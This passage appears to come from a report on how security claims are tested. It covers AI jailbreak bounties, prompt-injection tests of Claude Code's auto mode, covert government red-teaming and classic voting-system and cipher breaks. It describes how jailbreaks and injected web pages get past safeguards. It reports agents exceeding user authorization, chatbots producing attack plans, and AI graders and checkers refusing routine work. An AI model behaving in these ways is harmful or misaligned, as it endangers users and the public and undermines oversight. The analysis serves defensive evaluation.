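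One report at first seemed to succeed on all ten questions. Anthropic traced this to a programming error that let users receive some text after the filter had flagged it. The company did not count the report, because the filter itself had worked, but a customer might well count it, since the product still released the answers. The episode shows that the entrants could find a serious flaw.

In the demo, Anthropic accepted one of the four winning methods as universal. It called another borderline, because the entrant had to supply parts of an answer and adapt the method for several questions. The other two did not meet its definition. The distinction is reasonable if a method requires knowledge that a beginner lacks, but an attacker who uses a different method for each question can still get all eight answers.

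Sharma and colleagues also used the bounty to estimate the safeguard's practical benefit. Based on their most successful entrant, they assumed a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a dangerous project. Someone would then get detailed answers to all the steps of a ten-step project only about 0.6% of the time. The researchers present this as an illustration and acknowledge that it treats the steps as independent. The demo suggests they aren't, since a person who can get past the filter on seven questions has a good chance on the eighth.

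### Problems with the grading

Both contests used AI models to mark the answers. In the bounty, entrants could score points with very long replies that happened to mention items on the marking list. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the most successful entrants had mainly exploited the marking rather than defeated the filter. Some partial successes were therefore less dangerous than their scores suggested.

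The demo had the opposite problem because its grader, a version of Claude, refused to mark about 1% of all submissions and about 10% of those on the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that re-marking would have changed 0.26% of the results. Most of the affected users submitted again, and Anthropic re-marked the work of two people who had stopped one question short. The effect was small, but a grader that rejects winning answers can make a broken system appear secure, so organisers need to check rejected entries as carefully as winning ones.

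Anthropic thought the demo was easier to break than a real product would be, for two reasons. Entrants could find out from the grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. The company also left the filter unchanged all week, although in normal use it could watch for suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses. The first reason is strong, but the second depends on how well the monitoring works, which the demo did not test. Real attackers also have some advantages over contestants, because they can continue for longer than a week and have no reason to report what they find.

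### The 2026 successor

Anthropic's own later testing exposed more weaknesses in the original design, which judged a chatbot's replies without seeing the messages that prompted them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that reads both sides of the conversation. A low-compute check of the model's internal activity screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a filter that uses more compute. The final version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

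The researchers ran bounties on four versions, with top prizes of $25,000 to $35,000. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single method passed on more than five of eight questions. To pass, an answer needed half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

| Version | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 |
| Filter that sees both sides | 226,000 | 2 |
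| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 |

Entrants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak. For the original design, they had found four methods that passed on all eight questions. This apparently large improvement could be due to chance, because the final version received far fewer attacks. If the two designs were equally easy to break, there would still be about a 15% chance that the final version had at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities. The comparison is also inexact because the researchers replaced half of the questions and changed the rewards between the two tests.

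The most useful evidence about contests concerns the two-stage version. Bounty entrants made 569,000 queries, but none found a method that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert testers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort. As Schneier had warned could happen, many attempts by the people who happened to enter did not reveal what more skilled people could do.

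Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, stresses that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the final version. But finding none in 1,736 hours only rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about one per 580 hours of similar work. It would help to know how the experts who defeated the two-stage version fared against this one.

### The Washington voting trial

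In 2010 the elections board of Washington, D.C., planned to let overseas voters return their ballots through a website. It first held a mock election and invited anyone to attack the system. Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues (2012) describe their University of Michigan team's attack in *Attacking the Washington, D.C. Internet Voting System*.

The team took almost complete control of the election server within 48 hours. It replaced every vote and discovered how nearly everyone had voted. It got in through a tiny mistake in one line of code, which it found after reading the code for a few hours. Separately, the team got into network equipment that the city intended to use in the real election. It also found a file containing the login details that real voters were about to use.

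To make the break obvious, the researchers programmed the site to play their university's fight song after each vote. Officials took about 36 hours to respond. They learned of the problem when someone on a mailing list asked what tune the site played for successful voters. The board's intrusion detection system had missed the attack because it could not read encrypted traffic. Meanwhile, the team could see through two unprotected security cameras that the staff in the server room were still relaxed. A code review might have found the software mistake, but it could not have shown how slowly officials would notice an attack.

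The board stopped the test and abandoned online ballot return for that election. In his first account, Princeton CITP's *Hacking the D.C. Internet Voting Pilot*, the team's leader, Alex Halderman, praises the decision to hold an open trial, something many specialists had been urging election authorities to do.

When the Michigan team read the server's logs, it found only a handful of simple, unsuccessful attacks by other testers. Without that team, the mock election would probably have ended with no reported break, wrongly suggesting that the system was secure. The board planned to admit real voters three days later. Wolchok and colleagues suggest that few people took part because the board gave only three days' notice of the final start date and left their legal protection unclear. Schneier (2010) points out in *Hacking Trial Breaks D.C. Internet Voting System* that when a system survives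 such a test, outsiders don't know who attacked it, what they tried or how long they spent.

Some observers thought the published source code had given the team an unrealistic advantage. Wolchok and colleagues replied that a determined attacker could get the code by bribing an insider or breaking into a developer's computer. Researchers can't ethically do either, so giving them the code makes the test more realistic.

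### The Swiss Post contest and the code review

Switzerland provides the clearest comparison between a contest and expert reading, because people tested the same voting system both ways at almost the same time. Swiss Post, the national postal service, published the system's source code on 7 February 2019 and opened a four-week contest on 25 February. AFP's *Swiss govt offers reward for hacking its electronic vote system* (2019) gives the total prize money as 150,000 francs, including 50,000 for changing the count undetected.

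About 3,200 people registered. According to PortSwigger's *Researchers discovered 16 'minor' vulnerabilities in controversial online voting system*, 822 of them requested the voting cards needed to take part in the mock vote, and 80 submitted a total of 173 findings. The authorities confirmed 16 findings, all in the lowest category, and entrants received about $2,000 altogether. Outside readers of the code, however, found three critical errors, as Swiss Post acknowledges in *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019).

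The most important critics of Swiss Post's source code were Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague, who later set out its flaws with Haines in *How not to prove your election outcome*. The system was supposed to guarantee that nobody could change votes unnoticed as long as at least one of its server components remained honest. Each voter received a sheet of secret codes by post, one for each possible choice, and could check that the system sent back the right one. The servers then shuffled the encrypted votes to hide who had cast them, and produced a mathematical proof that they had not altered any.

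The researchers showed several independent ways to produce a valid-looking proof for manipulated votes. In one, nobody could check how the system had chosen certain numbers used in the shuffle, so a dishonest server that knew how those numbers were related could alter votes and still pass verification. Another flaw let a cheater choose the statement to be proved after the step that should have locked it in. Many of the system's components had sound security proofs, but these relied on assumptions that the system did not meet. One security report contained a proof method that seems correct, but the software used a different one.

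The contest was unlikely to expose these errors because its entrants were trying to break into the servers from outside, while the errors would have helped somebody who already controlled one. SCRT, which ran the contest, admitted that entrants could do very little to test for vote tampering on the servers because they had no direct access to them. The rules also excluded attacks on voters' own computers, printing companies and the cantons, the Swiss regions that run elections. Swiss Post correctly pointed out in March that the first critical error did not let anyone into the system, but the proofs were meant to protect voters if somebody did get in.

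Swiss Post's terms for reading the code could also have delayed disclosure, because they required researchers to wait 45 days after their last exchange with the owners before publishing a flaw. Lewis, Pereira and Teague used copies circulating online, declined any bounty, and published their first findings on 12 March, while the contest was still running. Haines and colleagues credit a Swiss regulation that gave everyone the right to study the code and publish the results.

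### What Switzerland changed

The cantons did not use the system in the May 2019 referendum or the October elections. One of the flaws also affected an older version that four cantons had used since 2016. Swiss Post said exploiting this flaw would have produced invalid votes, which officials would have noticed. It ruled out past manipulation. In June the Swiss government postponed making online voting an official option, citing the researchers' findings, according to Open Privacy Research Society's *Reseach into Cryptographic Vulnerabilities impacting the Swiss Post / Scytl e-voting System*.

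The government also reconsidered how it certified voting systems. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Review Swiss Post system with individual verifiability 2019* lists the outside experts the Chancellery hired to examine the older version, including Teague and Pereira. Independent examination continued alongside public testing of a redesigned system. According to Swiss Post, this work revealed a serious flaw in October 2021 in how the new system checked an election key. Haines, Pereira and Teague (2022), in *Report on the Swiss Post e-Voting System*, found the design much clearer, but wrote that the review was still "adding to the list of open questions rather than reducing it".

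Swiss Post now runs a permanent bounty for its e-voting system, with rewards of up to €230,000, and regularly invites the public to attack a test copy. Academics reading the specification have found cryptographic flaws through an earlier private bounty. The public attacks have mostly found other kinds of problems. Swiss Post's *Results from the 2025 public intrusion test* lists 26 reports, none about cryptography or source code, and one payment of €500.

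In July 2026 Swiss Post gave 20 selected testers wider access to its online voting system. Dauner, a Swiss Post spokesman, reports six confirmed findings and payments of about 38,000 francs in *Hacker test passed* (2026). The most serious finding could have made the voting server unavailable but could not have changed votes. Overall participation had also roughly doubled, so the wider access may not explain the increase in findings. Dauner presents the result as a test that the system passed. The government was more careful in 2019, when officials answered "No" in the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019* to the question of whether such a test aims to prove that online voting can't be hacked.

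### Rules that make a null result informative

When organisers help entrants, a successful attack is less alarming, but failure is more convincing evidence that the measure works. If people with the source code, server access and an automatic grader all fail, an outsider without them will probably find the task even harder. The access entrants get should match the safety claim. For example, to test whether a voting system can expose a dishonest server, an organiser has to let entrants control a server.

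The prize should be large enough to attract people as skilled as the expected attackers. Anthropic paid about $20 per estimated hour in the 2024 bounty ($95,000 in total) and about $15 per hour in the demo. Both are far below the $125 per hour that Schneier considered a modest professional rate in 1998. But money is only one incentive. The Michigan team and the critics of the Swiss code did the most damaging work in their cases without winning a prize. Clear legal protection and the right to publish may attract academics more than a larger prize would.

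Organisers also need to allow enough time and report how it was spent. If Anthropic's demo had lasted five days instead of seven, the company could have announced that nobody had completed it. A contest can record thousands of hours even though few people work long enough to find the hardest flaws. The bounty's active entrants spent an average of about 26 hours each, and the 339 people in the demo spent about 11. In the later bounties, the four methods that passed on every question against the original design took an average of 27 hours to develop, by the entrants' own estimates, and one against the next version took 100.

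Giving credit for partial success shows how close a system came to failing. In Anthropic's bounty, nine reports succeeded on more than six questions, which gave the company much more information than an unclaimed prize would have. But entrants who are paid for partial success may stop there, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. Cunningham and colleagues responded by paying more for universal methods than for narrow ones and adding a 5% bonus for each especially detailed answer.

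Finally, a null result is easier to interpret if the organiser says which kinds of attacker the contest represented. Professional testers already do this. In March 2026, Orange Cyberdefense (2026) spent 15 working days testing the Swiss system with access to its internal workings, and reported separate results for attackers with a voting card, attackers without one, and attackers who could reach the software officials use to manage election data.

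## Evaluations by commissioned, official and nonprofit testers

Unlike the organiser of a public contest, a company or government that appoints its own testers can choose people with the right skills. It can also give them more time and access, but it may decide what they look for. In the summer of 2026, a firm hired by Anthropic and a researcher working on his own tested the same safeguard within weeks of each other. The firm's attacks never succeeded, while the researcher's usually did.

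### Two tests of Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code is an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. It normally needs the user's permission before doing anything risky. In auto mode, a classifier (a second AI program) reviews the agent's actions instead and blocks those it rates as dangerous. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most subscribers in August 2026.

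Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a commissioned test by Trajectory Labs. The firm prepared 72 prompt-injection scenarios, which Anthropic did not see, and ran each one ten times. An attempt counted as successful if the agent did something irreversible, such as sending private data to an attacker. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode.

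On 26 August Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who specialises in AI agents, published an attack on Claude Code's auto mode with the model Opus 5. In the attack, the user asked for a summary of a web page, and the agent ran code supplied by the page's owner. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the counts for each variant.

| | Trajectory Labs | Johann Rehberger |
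| --- | --- | --- |
| Paid by Anthropic | Yes | No |
| Attacks | 72 scenarios, tuned against an older model, Opus 4.7 | Three variants, designed for auto mode with Opus 5 |
| Runs of each | Ten | Five |
| Successes | 0 of 720 for each model | 3 of 5, 3 of 5 and 4 of 5 |

The two results are compatible because Trajectory Labs tested the product against attacks developed for an earlier model, while Rehberger adapted his attack to this particular safeguard. He described his figures as representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Ten of his fifteen runs succeeded, which, if the runs were independent, is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 38% to 88%.

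Each of Rehberger's variants worked in most of its runs, while none of the firm's 72 scenarios ever worked. This suggests that the outcome depends mainly on the attack and much less on chance, so running each scenario ten times adds little information. If each scenario is counted only once, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the success rate of about 4% instead of about 0.4%, and even that applies only to scenarios like the ones the firm wrote.

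### What the commissioned test could measure

Trajectory Labs' attacks were not feeble. They succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when a similar automatic reviewer was switched on, and in 19.03% without it. These figures correspond to 42 and 137 successes out of 720. (OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.)

However, the test provides very little evidence about auto mode itself. With the classifier switched off, the attacks succeeded against the Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average, or about twice in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode could therefore have stopped only about two attacks, and a fall from two to none could easily be luck. As with the guardrails that Zhang, Guan and colleagues studied, the underlying models already resisted nearly all the attacks. The firm also used its own software to connect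 the agents to a web browser, without the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions, so Anthropic describes the results as a measurement of the models.

### Whether Rehberger broke the claim

Rehberger reported his attack to Anthropic, which told him that the product was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company called auto mode a convenience feature with a "best-effort classifier" rather than a security guarantee. Crosley adds that Anthropic closed the report as "Informative".

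This is consistent with the announcement, which said that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and advised users to review high-stakes changes themselves. Its main claim was that auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through permission requests. Rehberger did not test that claim, and a tired user might well have approved the same actions, since each looked harmless on its own.

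Anthropic's staff had made bolder claims informally. Programmer Simon Willison, who interviewed two of them on stage before the launch, quotes one as saying "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". The other wrote on Twitter that the announcement should have had a title about "defeating" the combination of conditions that makes prompt injection dangerous. The day after the announcement, Willison wrote in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that he wanted more independent confirmation. He also described a kind of attack he thought no version of auto mode could stop. Rehberger's results contradict the first informal claim but not the published one.

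The attack may also not count as prompt injection. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, accepted a reader's point that the agent never followed malicious instructions. It was misled by the environment it was working in. A test limited to prompt injection might therefore have left out Rehberger's attack, even though the user's computer would be just as compromised. In a few runs Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Willison and Rehberger both recommend running such agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to files and the internet, so that safety does not depend on a classifier's judgement.

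### Comparing auto mode with people

Anthropic's evidence for its main claim comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode stopped 800 commands that testers approved, and testers stopped only six that auto mode let through. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

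The testers had less reason to be careful than real users, because they worked in an environment set up for the study and had no projects of their own to lose. But the gap is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it. Anthropic reports that real users approve 97% of permission requests, though most of those requests are presumably harmless.

In a smaller exercise, Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It showed some of the successful attacks to Anthropic, which then improved the classifier. Apollo tested the classifier again, using a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. The separate set was particularly useful because re-testing only the disclosed attacks could not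 have shown whether Anthropic had fixed the underlying weaknesses or merely trained the classifier to recognise those examples. Anthropic highlights a fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7%, but this figure combines the disclosed and unseen attacks, so it may slightly overstate the improvement.

### An independent test of an earlier version

Researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich had already tested auto mode in the spring, without a commission from Anthropic. They studied accidents, not attacks. Anthropic had reported that the classifier missed 17% of the actions in which an agent exceeded what its user had authorised. Their paper, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), found a miss rate of 81%.

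They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting out-of-date files. Many of the requests were vague, and each simulated system contained both items the user was entitled to remove and similar ones that belonged to someone else. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, 142 of which went beyond the user's authority. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142.

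The two figures differ mainly because they come from different tasks. Anthropic's 17% came from mistakes that agents had made in real use, many of which were probably obvious. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They say the difference shows how much the result depends on the workload, not that Anthropic's measurement was flawed.

Another reason is that auto mode let the agent edit files inside the user's project without running the classifier, on the grounds that users could review and reverse such edits later. In the test, 93 of the 253 actions were edits of this kind, including 51 of the unauthorised ones. But this explains only a small part of the gap. Among the actions it examined, the classifier still missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the legitimate ones.

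Tasks that involved deleting old files produced 78 of the 115 misses. Without them, the miss rate would be 64%, still far above 17%. Auto mode had little practical benefit in this test. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode and 38 without any permission system, and because the researchers ran each task only once, the difference could be chance.

*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested newer checkers in November and found a promising remedy, which was to also give the checker an explicit statement of what the user had authorised. This cut Claude Code's miss rate from 67% to 8% and the share of legitimate actions it blocked from 42% to 2%. The miss rates are based on only 24 unauthorised actions, but the checkers in two rival products, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code, improved in the same way.

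The same researchers tried replacing Claude Code's checker with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5. The model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the checker's second stage, and Claude Code blocks any action for which it receives no verdict. As a result, only one of the 24 unauthorised actions got through, but the number of legitimate actions blocked rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

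### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that has tested leading AI models since November 2023, often in partnership with their developers. Its staff pose as attackers and try to get answers that a developer's policy forbids. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the staff found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. The jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards.

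The institute also found considerable progress. It compared two systems released six months apart, both of which had safeguards against helping with biological weapons. An expert defeated the first system's safeguards in ten minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Defeating the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

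This comparison involves only one successful search per system, and the length of a search is partly luck. If the two systems were equally hard to break and successes came at random at a steady average rate, the second search would still take at least 40 times as long as the first in about 1 in 41 comparisons. A real improvement is therefore likely, especially since the public weakness no longer worked, but the true ratio could be much smaller or larger than 40.

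Progress was also uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and the same model could be much easier to jailbreak on subjects other than biology. Models whose weights anyone can download were especially hard to protect, partly because the developer cannot fix copies it no longer controls.

Using data from a public competition, the institute found that differences in models' general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. It attributes most of the variation to how much effort companies put into their defences.

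### The GAO's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested chatbots without telling the companies that make them. In spring 2026 its staff sought help from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok with attacks that would cause mass casualties or economic damage. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released publicly on 18 November, reports that all four produced feasible plans, each in less than 12 hours.

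Two of the chatbots gave information about a bomb, and the other two gave information about attacking the electricity grid. The plans included specific targets, times and methods. GAO checked that the plans were viable through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. It acknowledges that the information was not new, but says the chatbots assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. The harm from such a failure depends largely on the time saved, because a safeguard cannot keep public information secret.

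Covert testing can cover safeguards that a public contest leaves out, such as monitoring for suspicious accounts, which Anthropic's 2025 demo did not test. GAO staff used the products as customers do. Their prompts triggered refusals, the removal of answers and account suspensions, but they still got past the safeguards with common techniques.

The results can't be used to rank the companies. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains that GAO randomly assigned the chatbots to the two scenarios and identified them only as A to D. Even if GAO had named them, a chatbot that helped with a bomb couldn't be ranked against one that helped with the grid, because they took different tests. According to Bot Mutiny, company officials generally responded that they would keep improving safety.

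### FAR.AI's estimates of cost

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, compared four models under identical conditions in July 2026. Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into components and wrote software to recombine them. They then sent several hundred thousand prompts to the models and estimated how much an attacker using this software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

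*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives these estimates:

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
| --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all subjects, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, estimated at more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, estimated at more than $14,000 |

Some of the successful jailbreaks used components that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. FAR.AI says that all the weaknesses it found are of known types that other companies already defend against. The weaker models' results are therefore hard to excuse, and the companies could improve these models fairly quickly.

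The results for the two models that held are evidence that safeguards can resist a large automated search. They are consistent with GAO's results for Claude and ChatGPT because the tests differed. GAO tested the products in the spring, before FAR.AI's comparison. Its staff needed only one plan and could adapt their approach to each refusal, whereas FAR.AI looked for a method that worked on most requests.

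FAR.AI calls its figures optimistic because they assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, adding expert knowledge increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also held back some attacks, and it warns that surviving its tests does not certify a model as secure.

### Why cost is more informative than pass or fail

Whether a safeguard passes or fails depends heavily on how hard the tester tries. A filter may withstand an afternoon of testing but fail against a team that has a month. Both systems that AISI compared would have failed a pass-or-fail test, and a buyer would not learn that one took 40 times as much effort to defeat as the other.

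A buyer can also compare the cost of defeating a safeguard with the resources of a likely attacker. A safeguard that costs $14,000 to defeat may stop a teenager but not a well-funded criminal group. If a test reports only a pass, the buyer has to guess which attackers it represented. Reporting the cost also gives companies an incentive to improve a safeguard they know is imperfect, since raising the cost of defeating it from $58 to $5,000 would be worthwhile even though both versions fail.

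The cost still depends on who is attacking. At Schneier's 1998 rate of $125 an hour, AISI's two searches would have cost about $21 and $875 in labour. These amounts aren't comparable with FAR.AI's, because the models differed and FAR.AI's figures are for an automated search rather than an expert's time. To be useful, a cost estimate therefore has to include the attacker's skill, tools and starting knowledge, much as a safety claim has to include a threat model.

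Finding an attack can also take much more effort than using it. Once somebody publishes a jailbreak, everyone else can easily copy it until the company fixes the weakness. AISI's ten-minute result is an example, since the expert started with a public weakness. Companies could report how long they take to fix a known jailbreak, along with how much effort it takes to find a new one.

Finally, attackers can choose the cheapest target. FAR.AI argues that someone refused by one model will probably try another. If several models could help equally with a weapon, the public's protection depends mostly on the $58 model, however strong the other models' safeguards are. Stronger safeguards matter more when only the best-protected models can give that help.

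### California's review of certified voting machines

A product can receive official approval without anyone seriously trying to break it. In 2007 California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, ordered a Top-to-Bottom Review of the state's voting systems. The machines of three manufacturers, Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia, already had state approval and had passed tests against federal standards by private laboratories that the manufacturers paid.

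Bowen commissioned the University of California to examine the machines again. Matt Bishop led the teams that attacked them, and David Wagner, who later helped to break many of the AI defences described above, led the teams that read the source code. In less than two months, the teams found serious weaknesses in all three systems, including ways to alter election results. Alex Halderman, whose team took over the Washington voting website three years later, was in the group that studied Diebold's code. That group found that malicious software on one machine could spread to others across a county.

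The manufacturers objected that the review was unrealistic because the experts had worked in a laboratory for weeks with the source code and unrestricted access to the machines, while a real attacker would face locks, seals, poll workers and checks on the count. Sequoia called the review a worst-case evaluation that did not measure the actual security risk.

This objection is partly valid, because the review did not estimate how likely an attack was in a real election. A county with good procedures could have prevented or detected some of the attacks. But the teams also got past some of the physical locks and seals, and election staff or a manufacturer's employees might have had much of the access the experts had. The time limit also favoured the manufacturers. Bishop reported that his teams felt they had too little time for a thorough examination and might have missed other serious flaws.

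Bowen withdrew approval from the three systems in August 2007 and approved them again with conditions. She limited most polling places to one Diebold or Sequoia touchscreen machine, mainly for voters with disabilities, and allowed wider use of Hart's machines under stricter security rules.

The laboratories that certified the machines checked whether they met a written standard, while Bishop's and Wagner's teams in the 2007 review looked for any way to defeat them, so the two groups reached different conclusions about the same products. Three systems are too few to calculate a general failure rate for certified machines, but a certificate clearly gave little assurance against a skilled attacker.

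### Terms of access in late 2026

The California teams could examine the source code because a state official had the power to withhold approval. Assessors of AI models depend much more on what each company agrees to show them. The autumn 2026 agreements give Anthropic and OpenAI different powers over what their assessors publish.

The METR team inside Anthropic has six members, and the company compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison somewhat overstates METR's independence, since a bank cannot choose its regulator or end the inspection. But Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can only require narrow removals, which METR can dispute in public. Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

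OpenAI's four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works on an agreed set of questions and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Four organisations may notice more than one would, particularly if they have different skills. But a narrow scope can prevent any of them from following up an unexpected problem, and a delay can make a finding useless to people deciding whether to use a new model.

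### The dismissals at OpenAI

Formal agreements also do not cover everything an assessor needs to know. Company staff can tell outsiders which tests produced strange results or which safeguards they worry about. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 was about this kind of contact.

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

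The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without knowing what information the researchers shared and what OpenAI's policies allowed. A company may have good reasons to protect some information, even from an evaluator it trusts. But if staff do not know what they may tell an assessor, many will probably say nothing, even to an assessor whose contract guarantees access. Written rules that name the permitted topics and give staff a protected way to raise concerns would reduce that risk.

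## Uninvited analysis of systems already in use

Some of the best-known breaks came from people who had neither been hired by the maker nor entered a contest. They bought or downloaded the product, or obtained documents about it, and compared what they found with the maker's claims, usually when customers were already relying on the product.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government announced Clipper, an encryption chip for telephones and computers. It was meant to give the public a strong cipher while still letting police decrypt conversations when they had legal authority to tap a line. At the start of each conversation, the chip sent an "access field" containing an encrypted copy of the conversation's key, which investigators could unlock with the help of two government agencies. A receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it received a valid access field. The safety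 claim was therefore that people could not easily use the cipher without also giving police access.

The NSA designed the cipher, Skipjack, and kept it secret, along with most details of the access field, but the government let five outside experts inspect the cipher. In *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) found no significant risk that anyone would break it in the next 30 to 40 years by trying every key, or that anyone could break it by a shortcut. They didn't have time for a full evaluation, so they mostly checked how the NSA had done its own. Their conclusion has held up so far. After the NSA published Skipjack in 1998, outsiders soon found an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds, but nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher.

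The panel postponed its report on the access system because parts of that system were unfinished. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, examined it the following year. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), he recalls that NSA staff lent him a prototype card with a related chip and, to his surprise, agreed that he could publish his results. They had suggested that he look for interesting applications but had not commissioned him to attack the card. He sent data to it through its normal interface and observed what it accepted, without learning how Skipjack worked.

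Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, reported that a chip recognised a valid access field only by a 16-bit checksum, so a random field had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. At 38 milliseconds per attempt, finding one took on average

65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 42 minutes

The sender could then communicate with ordinary users of the system, while the police would find only meaningless numbers in the field. With a 32-bit checksum, the same search would have taken about five years.

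NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* said its researchers had already known and accepted that a user could defeat the access feature by investing "substantial time and trouble". It correctly pointed out that the flaw did not expose anyone's messages and that the delay was too long for a live phone call. But NIST's accompanying fact sheet, reproduced in a mailing-list post titled *NIST responds to LEAF-blower* (Ferguson, 1994), called the search "not a formidable task". It explained that the designers had limited the whole field to 128 bits to satisfy industry, which left only 16 for the checksum. The NSA added safeguards to the production version of the card.

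Blaze's attack defeated the system for e-mail and stored files, where a 42-minute delay hardly matters, but not for telephone calls. It also weakened an argument for keeping the Skipjack cipher secret. Brickell and colleagues had warned that publishing Skipjack would let people build devices that evaded the access field, but Blaze evaded it using a card from the NSA, without knowing the cipher. AT&T was the only company that made a full product based on the system, and the government gave up on the idea by the end of the decade. Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened the end, but that the scheme would have failed anyway, partly because it required expensive hardware when software encryption was becoming almost free.

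### The MIFARE Classic card

Philips introduced the MIFARE Classic contactless card in 1994, and its former chip division, NXP, later sold it. Passengers used the card to pay fares in London and the Netherlands, and employees used it to open office doors. The maker advertised "approved authentication" and "advanced security levels", according to slides from a December 2007 talk at the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. The maker kept the card's cipher secret.

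The card's 48-bit key was a warning sign, because in 1998 a campaign group had built a machine that could search all the keys of a 56-bit cipher, which has 256 times as many. Nohl, Evans and colleagues concluded in *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* that the card's practical security had rested mainly on the belief that nobody outside the company knew the cipher.

Two groups recovered the cipher in different ways. Nohl and colleagues bought cards, photographed the layers of the chip through an ordinary microscope and worked out the circuit from the pictures. They found that the chip's "random" numbers were predictable. A group at Radboud University Nijmegen studied the signals between cards and readers, using a device that cost about €40 to build. The group's paper, *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues, 2008), describes how to recover a secret key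 in less than a second on ordinary hardware, at a time when about 200 million of the cards were in use.

Evertiq reported that NXP at first said it saw no need to change the encryption and the card was not used in security-critical products such as passports. By March 2008, NXP had conceded to customers that two groups had the algorithm and attacks faster than trying every key, in a statement reproduced on UVA Security Research Group's *NXP Statements* (2008). NXP advised customers to ask whoever had installed their systems whether they needed extra protection.

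In July, NXP went to court to stop the Radboud group from publishing. Radboud University Nijmegen (2008) says it told NXP and the Dutch government about the flaws in March, withheld the details after that, and sent NXP the paper in June, four months before it was due to appear. Computable, a Dutch trade magazine, reported that the university also offered to let an arbitrator decide the publication date, but that NXP did not accept. A judge barred the researchers from speaking while the case was pending.

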